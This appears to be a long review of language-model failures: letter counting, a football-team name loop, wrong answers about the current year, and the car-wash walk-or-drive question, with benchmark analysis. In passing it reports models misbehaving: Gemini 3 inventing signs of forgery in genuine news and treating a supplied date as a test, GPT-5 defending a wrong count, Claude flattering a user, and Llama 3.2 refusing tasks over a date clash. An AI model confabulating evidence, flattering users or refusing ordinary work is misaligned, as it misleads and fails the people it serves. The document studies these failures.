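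Dataconomy reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 still counted two r's in "strawberry", and suggested that the model counts the *tokens* that contain an r, which are "raw" and "berry". This explanation fails on "blueberry". If the word splits into "blue" and "berry", each token has one b, so the model should correctly answer two. But when the sociologist Healy (2025) asked GPT-5 how many b's are in "blueberry" on 7 August, the day of its release, it answered three and defended that answer through several rounds of objections.

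The blogger minimaxir (2025) repeatedly asked about a dozen models how many times the letter b appears in "blueberry". Only the chat version of GPT-5 was consistently wrong, and more than half of the models were right every time. GPT-5 answered three even when the prompt gave the word as single letters, so tokenisation alone can't explain the error.

### Tokens or counting?

Researchers disagree on how much of the problem is tokenisation and how much is counting. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025), the largest test, evaluated seven models on four kinds of question about 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a text collection. The prompt allowed only a final number, so the models couldn't spell the word out first.

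| Question | Example | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does a letter occur? | "s" in "mississippi" | 77% | 89% |
| How many different letters are there? | "balloon" | 48% | 66% |
| Where does a letter first occur? | "e" in "cheese" | 44% | 65% |
| Where does a letter last occur? | "n" in "cinnamon" | 32% | 63% |

Uzan and Pinter then examined which properties of words correlated with errors. For letter counts, accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in the word (−0.05 on average), which is evidence against tokenisation being the main cause of miscounting. The correlation with the true count was stronger (−0.31), with models doing worse the more often the letter occurred. On questions about position, however, GPT-4o was less accurate when the letter was inside a long token. This suggests that a long token obscures where its letters are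 more than which letters it contains.

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, went further and rejected tokenisation as the cause. They made models read the queried word as a series of single-letter tokens, and accuracy did not improve. This shows that changing a trained model's input doesn't repair it, but it is weaker evidence about the cause, because a model that learned from tokens like "berry" has had little practice with words in single letters. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) made the change earlier, by building letter information into the numbers that represent each token. With this change, the model's answer for "strawberry" went from two to three. One word is thin evidence, but the modified models also improved on standard benchmarks, most of which have no obvious connection to spelling.

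*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence that tokenization matters. It tested eight open models of up to 32 billion parameters on tasks that included counting all the characters in a word. Without reasoning mode, accuracy fell from 97.7% for English words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. Words with more tokens are also longer, though, so this drop could come from counting alone. A comparison with random strings of the same length is more informative. Tokenizers cut random strings into shorter pieces, which leaves the letters more exposed. Models did better on these strings than on words in 23 of the 25 comparisons with a clear difference, although one might expect gibberish to be harder. Another 172 comparisons showed no clear difference, so the effect is far from universal.

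In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They asked for letter counts of one, two or three and took the most likely next token as the answer. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Yet a simple classifier could read the correct count from the network's internal state at the end of the word more than 80% of the time, even when the model answered wrongly. Using the logit lens, they saw the last layers shift probability from the correct count toward a default answer, which for one Qwen model was nearly always "1". A classifier can find information that a network never uses, and these models are small and old, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that the models have no access to the letters.

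The two causes also seem to interact. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) found that letter counts were useful only when separators kept the letters apart and the model reasoned step by step. Even under good conditions, the model counted rare letters 6 to 12% more accurately than common ones, which neither explanation predicts.

### Spelling the word first, and reasoning mode

When a model writes "s, t, r, a, w" and so on before it counts, each letter becomes its own token. The model can then write a running tally beside each r, so each step requires at most adding one. Xu and Ma found that GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly in 82.4% of 500 words when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it solved all four of their word tasks perfectly.

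Models do this unprompted in reasoning mode, but the benefit is uneven. In Larni and colleagues' character-counting task, accuracy on the words with the most tokens was 75% with reasoning and 46.2% without. On palindromes, words that read the same in both directions, reasoning raised Qwen3.6 27B's accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5% when the prompt contained no examples, but lowered it from 95.2% to 88.6% when the prompt contained four worked examples. Gemma 4 31B did about equally well with and without reasoning on the easier tasks. No model could reliably copy out the characters between two given positions in a long document; the best score was 6.75%.

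These gains don't show which part of the written reasoning produces them. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proposes testing this by giving the model a correct spelling of the word in one condition and a corrupted spelling in another, then checking whether the count changes to match. If it does, the model is counting the letters it was given. GPT-5 answered that a word written out in single letters had three b's, which suggests that models don't always count those letters.

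There is no comparable measurement for the football question. Landymore suspected that ChatGPT had used its fast model instead of its reasoning model. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding on the senators, but it remains a guess.

### What would separate the explanations

Tokenisation is the weakest of the three explanations for the football loop. The model in Mariani's transcript judged every final letter correctly, and the "s" of a plural is as much grammar as spelling. Zhang and colleagues' senator questions led to the same kind of false "yes" without involving letters. Still, the last letters of 32 names may be harder for a model to use before it has written any of the names, so tokenisation could contribute to the wrong opening.

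Asking whether any NBA team's name doesn't end in "s" would be a simple control, because the correct answer is "yes" (the Heat and the Jazz are examples). A model that has trouble with final letters should have trouble here too. If the problem is early commitment, the reply should be short and correct, because the opening claim is true and the model can find a team to support it. Another test of early commitment would be to ask the model to list all 32 football teams with their last letters before answering, which should prevent the loop.

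Testing the role of retractions requires a different experiment, using two copies of one model, with only one trained on text that contains corrections. Both should start with the false "yes". The copy trained on corrections should then loop, while the other should name the Dolphins and defend that answer. Nobody seems to have published any of these tests for the football question.

### Reports from 2026

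On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official account on X announced that it could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry". TechRadar (2026) reported that users promptly asked about other fruit. According to 9to5Google, ChatGPT repeatedly answered that "cranberry" has one r. 9to5Google also mentioned suspicions that OpenAI had hardcoded the strawberry answer. Training on a question that had become famous could produce the same pattern, as with the seahorse. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* had already reported in November 2025 that leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got "strawberry" right but made mistakes on small variations of the question. A correct answer about "strawberry" is therefore no longer much evidence that a model can spell.

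In May 2026, the blogger smileplease (2026) got ChatGPT to answer that "strawberry" contains three e's, when it has one. The blogger identified the model as GPT-5.3 from ChatGPT's own answer, which is poor evidence. In August 2025, GPT-5 identified itself as GPT-4o when The Journal, an Irish news site, asked which model it was.

The football loop still occurred in mid-2026. A forum user, LoveRainbow, had asked others for questions that ChatGPT gets wrong, tried this one and posted the reply. It begins with "Yes" and the claim that several names qualify, then lists and rejects the Bears, Dolphins, Patriots, Bills, Titans and Commanders. The Miami Heat and the Utah Jazz also appear again. This time the final answer is "no", but it is garbled, stating that all 32 nicknames end in "s" "except none". Another user remembered a much worse answer from a couple of months before. The post doesn't name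 the model or mention reasoning mode, so it shows only that some version of ChatGPT still answered this question before checking it.

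## What year it is

The answer to the football question stays the same for years, so a model can learn it from training text. The current year changes every January, so a model's training text will give the wrong year if the model stays in use long enough. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes at the top of search results, got the year wrong in May 2025 and again in January 2026. ChatGPT and Claude also had trouble with the question that January.

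### "Is it 2025?"

*Don't Google "Is it 2025?" unless you want to laugh* (Android Authority, 28 May 2025) reported that a Reddit user had asked Google "Is it 2025?" and the AI Overview had answered that it was 2024, though it had the day and month right. Android Authority tried the search and also got a wrong answer. Searching "What year is it?" didn't trigger an overview, and Google just showed "2025".

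Search Engine Land's *Is it Tuesday?* (2025) collected more examples the next day, a Thursday. One overview stated that it both was and was not 2025. Another gave the date correctly as 29 May but called it a Wednesday. The model may have given the right weekday for the wrong year, since 29 May 2024 was a Wednesday. But one overview correctly answered that the next day was Friday.

*Google fixes bug that led AI Overviews to say it's now 2024* (Mehta, 2025) reports that AI Overviews still gave Mehta the wrong year on Thursday morning and that Google fixed the bug late that day. Google gave no cause and said only that it was "actively working on an update to address this type of issue".

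Android Authority's *Google's AI Overview now correctly answers it's 2025* (2025) noted that the source cited for the answer kept changing after the fix. This suggests that a model was still writing the answer from search results instead of Google having stored a correct one. The warning that AI responses may include mistakes was no longer hidden behind a "Show more" button.

### "Is 2027 next year?"

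Firstpost's *‘2026 is next year’* (2026) quotes a Google AI Overview that a user posted on X in early January 2026: "No, 2027 is not next year. 2026 is next year". The answer would have been correct about a week earlier. Storyboard18's *Google AI Overview wrongly states 2026 is next year, Elon Musk reponds* (2026) reported on 7 January that Google seemed to have turned off the overview for that exact question. Adding "AI Overview" to the search brought the error back. Google's AI Mode, which ran on the newer Gemini 3, answered similar questions correctly.

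By the middle of the month, the overview had the right year but still gave a wrong answer. *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (Landymore, 2026) quotes its claims that 2027 is "two years away from the current year (2026)" and that "next year is 2028, and the year after that is 2027". The overview correctly added that 2027 starts on a Friday. Another overview gave the current year as "2025 (as of early 2026)". Reddit posts showed that the wrong answers had persisted for well over a week.

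Landymore also asked other models the same question. The free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, answered "2027 is not next year", then wrote "Wait — sorry" and corrected itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began with "No", then gave the date as Thursday, 15 January 2026, concluded that next year would be 2027, and took back the "No". It also told the user "you're right to question this", although the user had not questioned anything. Gemini 3 answered correctly.

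### Why a model has to be told the date

A language model has no clock. *Importance of Time Information in Gemini and Current Time Handling* (tanaikech, 2025) reports that Gemini, used through Google's API without a date, produced the reply "I simply don't know what the current date is". When the system prompt included the date, Gemini used the correct one. Many developers include the date in the system prompt, as Meta does for Llama 3, and search results can also contain it.

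A language model's weights come from training on text written in many different years, and "this year" in each text means the year it was written. At least one earlier year appears more often than the latest one, because people keep writing about a year long after it ends.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, counted how often each year follows the word "In" in the training text of OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. The pretraining text ran to 2023, but the most common year was 2008 in its first stage and 2010 in its second. Before post-training, the models' answers to ten prompts about the current year averaged between 2011 and 2016, and the models gave their chosen year a probability of only about 5%. After the first step of post-training, which uses example conversations, they settled on 2023 with a probability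 above 50%.

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested whether the years in those conversations caused the change by retraining a model on copies with every number from 1000 to 9999 increased by 200. The retrained model gave the current year as 2223.

Post-training therefore gives a model a default year near the end of its training text, and this year is often out of date by the time people use the model. A date in the prompt has to override the default. This fails when the prompt contains no date, when the model rejects the date, or when it accepts the date but reasons wrongly from it.

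### No date supplied

Gemini's reply to tanaikech is about the best a model can do without being given the date. A model could also estimate the year, and its best guess should be later than its knowledge cutoff because people use a model only after its training ends. It is a mistake for the model to state its default year as a fact.

"2026 is next year" fits this error, because it follows from a default year of 2025. The model could also have taken 2025 from web pages written before New Year, which a search in the first week of January would still have returned. Google hasn't published the prompt, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

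Stating the date can also correct answers to questions that don't mention it. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined cases in which four open models preferred an outdated fact even though researchers could elicit the newer one. Starting the prompt with a date recovered the newer fact in 61–81% of these cases. This rate applies only to facts the researchers had already shown the model knew, and their attempt to detect these conflicts between old and new facts in advance did little better than chance.

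### A date supplied but disbelieved

The May 2025 overviews probably belong here. A model cannot learn today's date from its training text, so when an overview gave the right day and month, the model must have received some information about the date. If that information included the year, the model replaced 2025 with 2024.

A Gemini model had already done this by April 2025, when a user posted *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* on Google's developer forum, with a passage from the model's reasoning about a script. In that passage, the model called dates in 2025 "far in the future" and attributed them to a faulty clock on the user's machine. When the user asked what day it was, the model apologised for its "complete error" and then wrote that 3 April 2025 was "only about a year from now".

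The best-known case is from November 2025, when Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried Gemini 3 the day before its release. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a repost of a TechCrunch report, retells his account. Karpathy told the model that the date was 17 November 2025, and it accused him of trying to trick it. When he showed it news articles, images and search results, it called them AI-generated fakes and described the "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy then realised that he had left the search tool off. After he turned it on, the model found that the headlines were real and wrote "My internal clock was wrong".

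Some suspicion was reasonable, because a model without search can't check what a user shows it, and people try to fool chatbots with fakes. The "dead giveaways" are harder to excuse because, like the reasons for the sugar cube, they were confabulations. The model invented signs of forgery in genuine material to support a conclusion it had already reached.

The behaviour Karpathy described in one conversation also appears with search switched on. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning from February 2026. When asked who leads the US Department of War, the model gave a reasonable answer, but its reasoning had described the search results as "alternate reality or satire" because they were dated 2026. On another question, the prompt correctly gave the date as 12 February 2026, and the model's reasoning treated this as further evidence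 of a test.

The model still reached a reasonable answer nearly every time, but it spent time and tokens on imagined scenarios. A test that grades only final answers would miss the problem. One commenter wondered whether the suspicion is a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, but nobody in the discussion tested this.

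Google's *プロンプト設計戦略* ("prompt design strategies") advises developers to tell Gemini 3 Flash that it "MUST follow the provided current time" when it writes search queries, and to add "Remember it is 2026 this year". It also recommends stating the model's knowledge cutoff, January 2025. The added reminder suggests that supplying the date is not always enough.

However, stating the cutoff can also cause problems. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) examined Llama 3.2 3B, whose standard prompt gives a cutoff of December 2023 directly above today's date. Setting today's date to one in 1941 lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 18.8 percentage points. A date in 1963 lowered its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by 20.8 points. The losses came largely from refusals, one of which included the claim that 1 July 1963 "is not a valid date".

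When the researchers changed the stated cutoff to 1900, so that the two dates no longer clashed, the losses shrank to 0 and 5.2 points, which is good evidence that the clash caused most of the loss. Four other models whose prompts also include both dates showed no significant loss, so the problem depends on how developers train a model. Dates in the 1940s are also a much harsher test than the gap of a year or two that a deployed model normally faces.

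### A date accepted but wrongly reasoned from

The overview that put 2028 before 2027 failed even though it had the current year right. Its claim that 2027 is "two years away" would be true in 2025, so the model may have mixed the year it assumes by default with the year it was given. The rest of the error follows from the opening "No". After denying that 2027 is next year, the model had to name a different year, and it named 2028.

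ChatGPT and Claude both gave a wrong answer before checking, as in the football loop, but then gave the right year. They needed only one correction because the right year was easy to work out from the date they had just written.

Models can also get calendar arithmetic wrong without a misleading first word. In *Does the Gemini API natively know the current date*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user gave several Gemini models a list of dates in the current year and asked for the weekdays. The models got many wrong.

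| Answer | Model and date | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|
| It is 2024 (with the right day and month) | AI Overviews, May 2025 | Date disbelieved |
| It both is and is not 2025 | AI Overviews, May 2025 | Wrong reasoning |
| The 2025 news is fake | Gemini 3, November 2025 | Date disbelieved |
| "2026 is next year" | AI Overviews, early January 2026 | No date supplied |
| "the current year is 2025 (as of early 2026)" | AI Overviews, mid-January 2026 | Date disbelieved |
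| "next year is 2028" | AI Overviews, mid-January 2026 | Wrong reasoning |
| "2027 is not next year", then a correction | GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, January 2026 | Wrong reasoning |

The entries for AI Overviews are inferences from the wording of the answers, and the entries that give 2024 or 2025 as the current year are the least certain.

### The year a model states and the year its verbs imply

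Oddly, a model can write "the current year is 2026" and "2027 is not next year" in the same reply. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest this may be because the model has two separate notions of the current year.

Researchers measured the year a model states by asking it directly. To measure the year its predictions imply, they gave it the fragment "In [year] there" and recorded the probabilities of the next word. A model that continues "In 1960 there" with "was" is treating 1960 as past. The *implied year* is the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" together are more probable than "was" and "were". In 13 models that had only been pretrained, the implied year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training text, so it is a good estimate of an undisclosed cutoff.

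The researchers then put "The current year is" and a target year in the system prompt, for each year from 1900 to 2250. A small OLMo 2 model that they had trained with such prompts stated the target year 94.6% of the time, but its implied year matched the target only 1.7% of the time and always fell between 2019 and 2030. For example, when the prompt gave the year as 2041, the model stated 2041, but its verbs switched to the present or future tense at 2024.

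Newer models showed the same split between stated and implied years. Qwen3.5 9B always stated the supplied year, but its implied year matched the supplied one only about 1% of the time. Qwen3.5 27B had the highest implied-year score, 53.3%. Editing the model's weights could change either year, but no edit changed both.

These percentages overstate the practical problem. Most of the 351 target years are decades away from the training data, and a model that can't match its verb tense to 1930 may still handle a change from 2025 to 2026. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, and the test used unfinished sentences containing "there" rather than questions from users.

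Still, the split could explain the January answers. If "next year" draws on the implied year while "the current year is" draws on the prompt, a model would first answer "No" and then state the right date. Asking in 2026 whether *2026* is next year would test this. A model relying on an outdated implied year of 2025 should answer "Yes", while one merely inclined to open with "No" would correctly answer "No".

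### The repair and the recurrence

Google's May fix worked for the question that had embarrassed the company, but it did not make AI Overviews use the current year reliably. In early January, AI Overviews again put the present one year back by answering that "2026 is next year." Outsiders cannot tell whether Google had fixed only the one question or had made a broader change that later failed.

The first response in January looks narrower. Android Authority noted that Google has said it uses unhelpful overviews to adjust which searches trigger one, and turning off the overview for a single wording fits that practice. This removed the answer shown in the screenshot people were sharing, but the model still gave the wrong year when the wording changed. Reliably supplying the model with the date would not have been enough either, since the "2028" answer already had the right year.

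A change of model probably did more. AI Overviews had relied mostly on the Gemini 2.5 family (Whitwam, *AI Overviews gets upgraded to Gemini 3*, 2026), but by 28 January Gemini 3 was the default worldwide (Search Engine Roundtable, *Gemini 3 Powering Google AI Overviews Globally*, 2026). Gemini 3 had answered the question about 2027 correctly, though the LessWrong examples of its disbelief date from two weeks after the switch.

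Nobody seems to have published a test of how the leading models of late 2026 handle these questions. Publicity may have helped models with the seahorse emoji question, but it won't help here because the answer changes every year. A model that learned from the January coverage that 2027 is next year will be wrong from 1 January 2027, unless it checks the date.

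## Walking or driving to the car wash, and how such failures are measured

In February 2026 people began sharing a question that gives a model all the information it needs, unlike a question about the current year when nobody has told the model the date. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) traces the question to a Mastodon user named Kevin, who put it to Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, all of which advised walking.

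The models also gave reasons. Most wrote that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel, which is true but irrelevant. Some reasons made no sense. In Opper's published raw results, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that walking "will allow you to easily transport your car to the wash".

Researchers have tested this question in more ways than the seahorse or football questions, and the methods sometimes disagree about the same model.

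### One run and ten runs

Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports a test by the vendor Opper. Each of 53 models received the question without a system prompt and had to choose "walk" or "drive" and fill in a reasoning field. On a single run, 11 models chose "drive", the right answer. When Wunderlich asked each model ten times, only five were right every time: Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and the older 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 were right some of the time, and 33 were never right.

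GPT-5 passed the single run but was right in only seven of the next ten. If its true rate is 70%, a tester who asks once will usually record a pass, even though the model gives three users in ten the wrong advice. Its chance of passing ten runs in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. A single run can also make a model look worse than it is. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, failed its single run and was then right in six of ten.

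The single run did give a good estimate of the average across models. In that run, 11 of 53 answers were correct (21%), compared with 106 of 530 (20%) in the longer test. Good and bad luck largely cancel over 53 models, but the result of a single run for any one model can still be due to luck.

Ten runs is also a small sample. A model that is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting all ten right, and a model that is right 10% of the time has the same chance of getting none right. Wunderlich's description of the top five as the only reliable models is therefore too strong. The chance of a perfect score from a model that is right 90% of the time falls below 5% only at 29 runs.

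Repeating the question also doesn't show whether a model reached the correct answer through sound reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" on the single run, and its stated reason was that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the next ten runs it gave much the same explanation but chose "walk" every time.

### Forced choice and the location of the car

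Forcing the model to choose between walking and driving makes scoring easy. Jo instead let the model answer freely, and the first scoring program searched the replies for the words "walk" and "drive". Nearly every reply discussed both, so the program classified them as ambiguous and reported 0% correct for every prompt. Jo had to replace it with one that looked for recommendations such as "should drive".

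However, a forced choice rules out some sensible replies, such as asking where the car is. If the models answered before writing their reasoning, which is the order in Opper's records, they may also have committed to an answer too early, as GPT-4 did on the questions about senators.

The reasons models give for walking count against the usual defence of them, which is that the question is unclear. Some models recommend walking because it saves fuel or the trouble of starting the engine, which only makes sense if the car is at home and could make the trip. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes a social media user who called the example "stupid and unclear". The car might already be at the car wash, or the person might want to check the queue first. People also rarely ask a question whose answer is obvious, so a listener may search for a reading in which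 walking makes sense.

In one experiment, Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was at home and her Honda Civic was in the driveway. The number of correct replies rose from 0 to 6 out of 20. Ambiguity may therefore explain some of the errors, but the model usually failed even when told where the car was.

A change of wording can have a larger effect. In one version of Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a poll of six models, the user asked whether to walk or "take my car". All six chose the car, including GPT-5.4, which often fails on questions of this type. The new wording presents the car as something to bring, which strongly hints at the answer. (Perplexity's Sonar Pro had also searched the web and cited articles about the test.) A careful test therefore uses several paraphrases.

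### What 10,000 people answered

Many people objected that humans would fail too, so Wunderlich had the company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the same forced-choice question. Of these, 71.5% chose "drive", and seven of the 53 models did better. As with the question about Moses and the Ark, many people get this seemingly easy question wrong, so a single answer of "walk" is weak evidence that a model lacks something every person has.

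Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5 is about as reliable as the average human, but the two figures behind this comparison measure different things. The human figure, 71.5%, is the share of people who were right when asked once, while GPT-5's 70% is the share of runs in which one model was right. Most of the people who were right might well answer "drive" every time they were asked.

Some participants may also have tapped a button without reading. Random tapping would be right half the time, so 57% of participants would have had to do it to account for all the errors, but it could easily account for some. People do better when they take care. In *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), paid, trained raters judged 100 everyday scenarios with a similar hidden requirement and chose the right action 96% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only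 scenarios on which the raters largely agreed.

The human baseline does not make the models' advice any better either. A user who asks wants the car washed, and 33 of the models gave the wrong answer all ten times.

### Moving the car wash further away

Li and colleagues' most detailed experiment replaces right and wrong with a score. They took seven models whose weights are public, added the word "Final:" after the question, and read off the probabilities of WALK and DRIVE as the next word. The score is the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the first probability minus that of the second:

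s = ln p(WALK) − ln p(DRIVE)

A positive score means the model favours walking. At 2.2, WALK is about 9 times as probable as DRIVE, and at 13.8 it is about a million times as probable. The score can therefore distinguish two models that would both answer "walk" every time.

With the car wash at 100 metres, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings tested. Their average scores ranged from 2.2 to 13.8. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b favoured driving, with an average of −2.4.

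The researchers then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As a control, they did the same with a question about going out for coffee, for which only the distance matters. If the need to bring the car decides the answer, the car wash score should stay below zero at every distance, and Li and colleagues expect it to be flat. If the need is just one consideration among others, the car wash curve should have the same shape as the coffee curve and merely lie lower:

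s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ

Here *d* is the distance and δ is a negative number, the shift that the car causes.

The results fit the second pattern. Across the seven models, the correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, and the average shift ranged from −2.0 to −10.1. Four of the models illustrate this range.

| Model | Coffee, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | Coffee, "drive" first wins at | Car wash, "drive" first wins at |
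|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3 32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| gpt-oss-20b | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

At a distance of 10 metres, Qwen3 32B gives walking about 4,400 times the probability of driving when the goal is to get coffee, and about 130 times when the goal is to get a car clean. The car-cleaning goal therefore makes driving relatively more probable, but not enough to change the model's answer.

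The row for gpt-oss-20b shows why the control matters. This model favours walking to a coffee shop 100 kilometres away, which suggests that it simply prefers the word WALK in this format. This preference affects both curves equally, so subtracting one from the other removes it.

Li and colleagues argue that even gpt-oss-120b doesn't treat the car as decisive, since its score also falls with distance, and that it gets the question right because its preference for walking is weak. This is plausible but not proven. The model's score stays below zero at every distance, and it is reasonable to be surer about driving when the car wash is 100 kilometres away, since the distance is then a second reason to drive. The shift also varies more than the formula suggests, and for Qwen3 8B it is −8.8 at 10 metres, against an average of −4.9.

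The researchers repeated the experiment with a petrol station and a tyre shop, and found the same patterns. The tyre shop is a poor test, though, because the user has a flat tyre and the "correct" answer is to drive on it, which the same paper elsewhere gives as an example of something impossible.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues changed the goal or the distance in the question. When they blanked out the distance or made it vaguer, every model moved toward driving, while changes to the goal had smaller effects in no consistent direction. The ratio between the two effects depended on the replacement. For Qwen3 8B, the distance had 38 times the effect of the goal when the new phrases contradicted the old ones ("100km away", "buy a coffee"), but only about 8 times when they were vague. The researchers therefore rely on the distance curves and treat these ratios as rough.

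All these scores measure a model's immediate preference, before it has written any reasoning. They don't reliably predict its answers in another format. In Wunderlich's test, gpt-oss-120b was right in only one of ten runs.

### When walking is the right answer

A model may answer "drive" because it accounts for the car having to be at the car wash, or because it answers "drive" to all such questions. One can tell which by asking about a trip to the same car wash to buy a gift card. Only a model of the first kind should switch to "walk".

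Li and colleagues built 100 such pairs, called CORE-100. The two versions of a scenario differ by a small edit that reverses the right answer, such as replacing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. They ran each version seven times on ten models in July 2026, and defined *selectivity* as the rate at which a model respects the requirement when it applies, minus the rate at which the model acts on the requirement when the requirement doesn't apply. A model that always answers "drive" scores 100% on the original question but has a selectivity of zero.

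| | Respects the requirement when it applies | Acts on it when it doesn't apply | Selectivity (from unrounded rates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models acted on a requirement that wasn't there more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real requirement, so it would rank first on an ordinary test, but it ranks fourth when both versions count. The models' errors on the second version show that a correct "drive" is weak evidence that a model thought about the car, even if those errors may seem harmless because someone who drives to buy a gift card still gets it.

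The viral car wash question belongs to the type on which models still do worst, where the hidden requirement is that some object be present at the destination. The ten models respected this requirement 73% of the time, compared with 92% to nearly 100% for other types, such as opening hours. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on one's car, models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average. The set seems to omit the car wash scenario itself, whose label is on a list of 15 that failed the human raters' checks even after a rewrite. The paper doesn't record which check it failed.

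The distance also matters beyond the single car wash question. In an earlier and looser set of 500 prompts, Li and colleagues wrote 19 scenarios, each with a strong, medium and weak version of the misleading cue. For example, the car wash was 50 metres, a ten-minute walk or two miles away. Average accuracy was 70% with the strong cue, 76% with the medium one and 84% with the weak one.

The pairs also revealed a problem with judge models, which had already caused problems in SeahorseBench. When the researchers told a GPT-5.4 judge which requirement a scenario was about, it marked 95 of 96 correct replies as wrong in the versions where the requirement didn't apply. When it was given only the question, the correct answer and the reply, it graded all 480 replies correctly.

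### Prompts that correct the answer

An interview-coaching product called InterviewMate had answered "drive" when other systems had not, and Jo wanted to know which part of a system prompt makes a model give that answer. Jo tested six prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20 times each, with the car wash 100 metres away.

| System prompt | Correct out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 |
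| Role and facts about the user and her car | 6 |
| Role and STAR | 17 |
| Role, STAR and the facts | 19 |
| All of these and some retrieved background | 20 |

STAR stands for Situation, Task, Action, Result, a scheme job applicants use to structure their answers. Here it makes the model write down the task before it recommends anything, so the task becomes part of the input for the recommendation. The task was about the car, for example getting it to the car wash, in all 17 correct replies to the STAR prompt, and about the person in the three wrong ones.

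Jo also credits the facts with 10 percentage points and the retrieved background with 5, but these gains amount to two replies and one reply, which could easily be chance. Jo's "recovery paradox", the finding that STAR makes errors harder to correct, could also easily be chance, because it rests on only three errors made with STAR. When Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected two of those three errors, and nearly always corrected itself when it had answered without STAR.

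*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) repeated the test two weeks later on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short STAR prompt, the model was right 100 times out of 100. Jo then used InterviewMate's current system prompt, which contains the same STAR instructions among more than 60 lines of other guidance. The model was right 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 times out of 20 with another.

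Jo attributes the collapse to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to begin with its conclusion. In a separate manual trial, a reply opened with "Short answer: Walk.", went through the STAR steps, noted that the car had to be at the car wash, and then advised the user to drive. This is a shorter version of the football loop, in which the model also answers before checking and then corrects itself.

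But that reply is not typical of the failures. In the 20 wrong replies with the first profile, Jo's scoring program found no mention that the car had to be at the car wash. The long prompt sets a length of 30 to 60 words for most answers, so the model may have had little room for the STAR steps. Testing the prompt without the answer-first instructions, and separately without the word limit, would show which one causes the errors. Jo also didn't run Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so nobody can tell how much of the 100% came from STAR and how much from the newer model.

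Neither experiment checked whether STAR makes a model recommend driving when walking is right. Li and colleagues ran this kind of check on three related prompts with four models. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved selectivity, with a gain of 0.04 when DeepSeek R1 had to break the goal into steps. Asking GPT-5.4 to start by listing the necessary conditions barely changed its accuracy where a requirement applied, but made it act on absent requirements 5 percentage points more often. Two of the four models already scored 96% or more where a requirement applied, so they had little room to improve there. Still, a prompt that raises accuracy on one question from 0% to 85% does not necessarily make the model better at noticing hidden requirements.

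### Impossible tasks with many numbers

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) call the tendency to favour a conspicuous detail, such as a distance, over an unstated requirement *salience bias*. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling up a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The requests include figures that could prompt a calculation. A model passes if it identifies the problem and doesn't produce a plan that ignores it.

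Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, passing 54.8% of the items. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%, and eight models passed fewer than 30%. The more irrelevant numbers an item contained, the less often models passed it. These rates don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers rewrote items until a strong model failed them. The researchers also kept five versions of each trap, so the benchmark contains only about 229 different traps.

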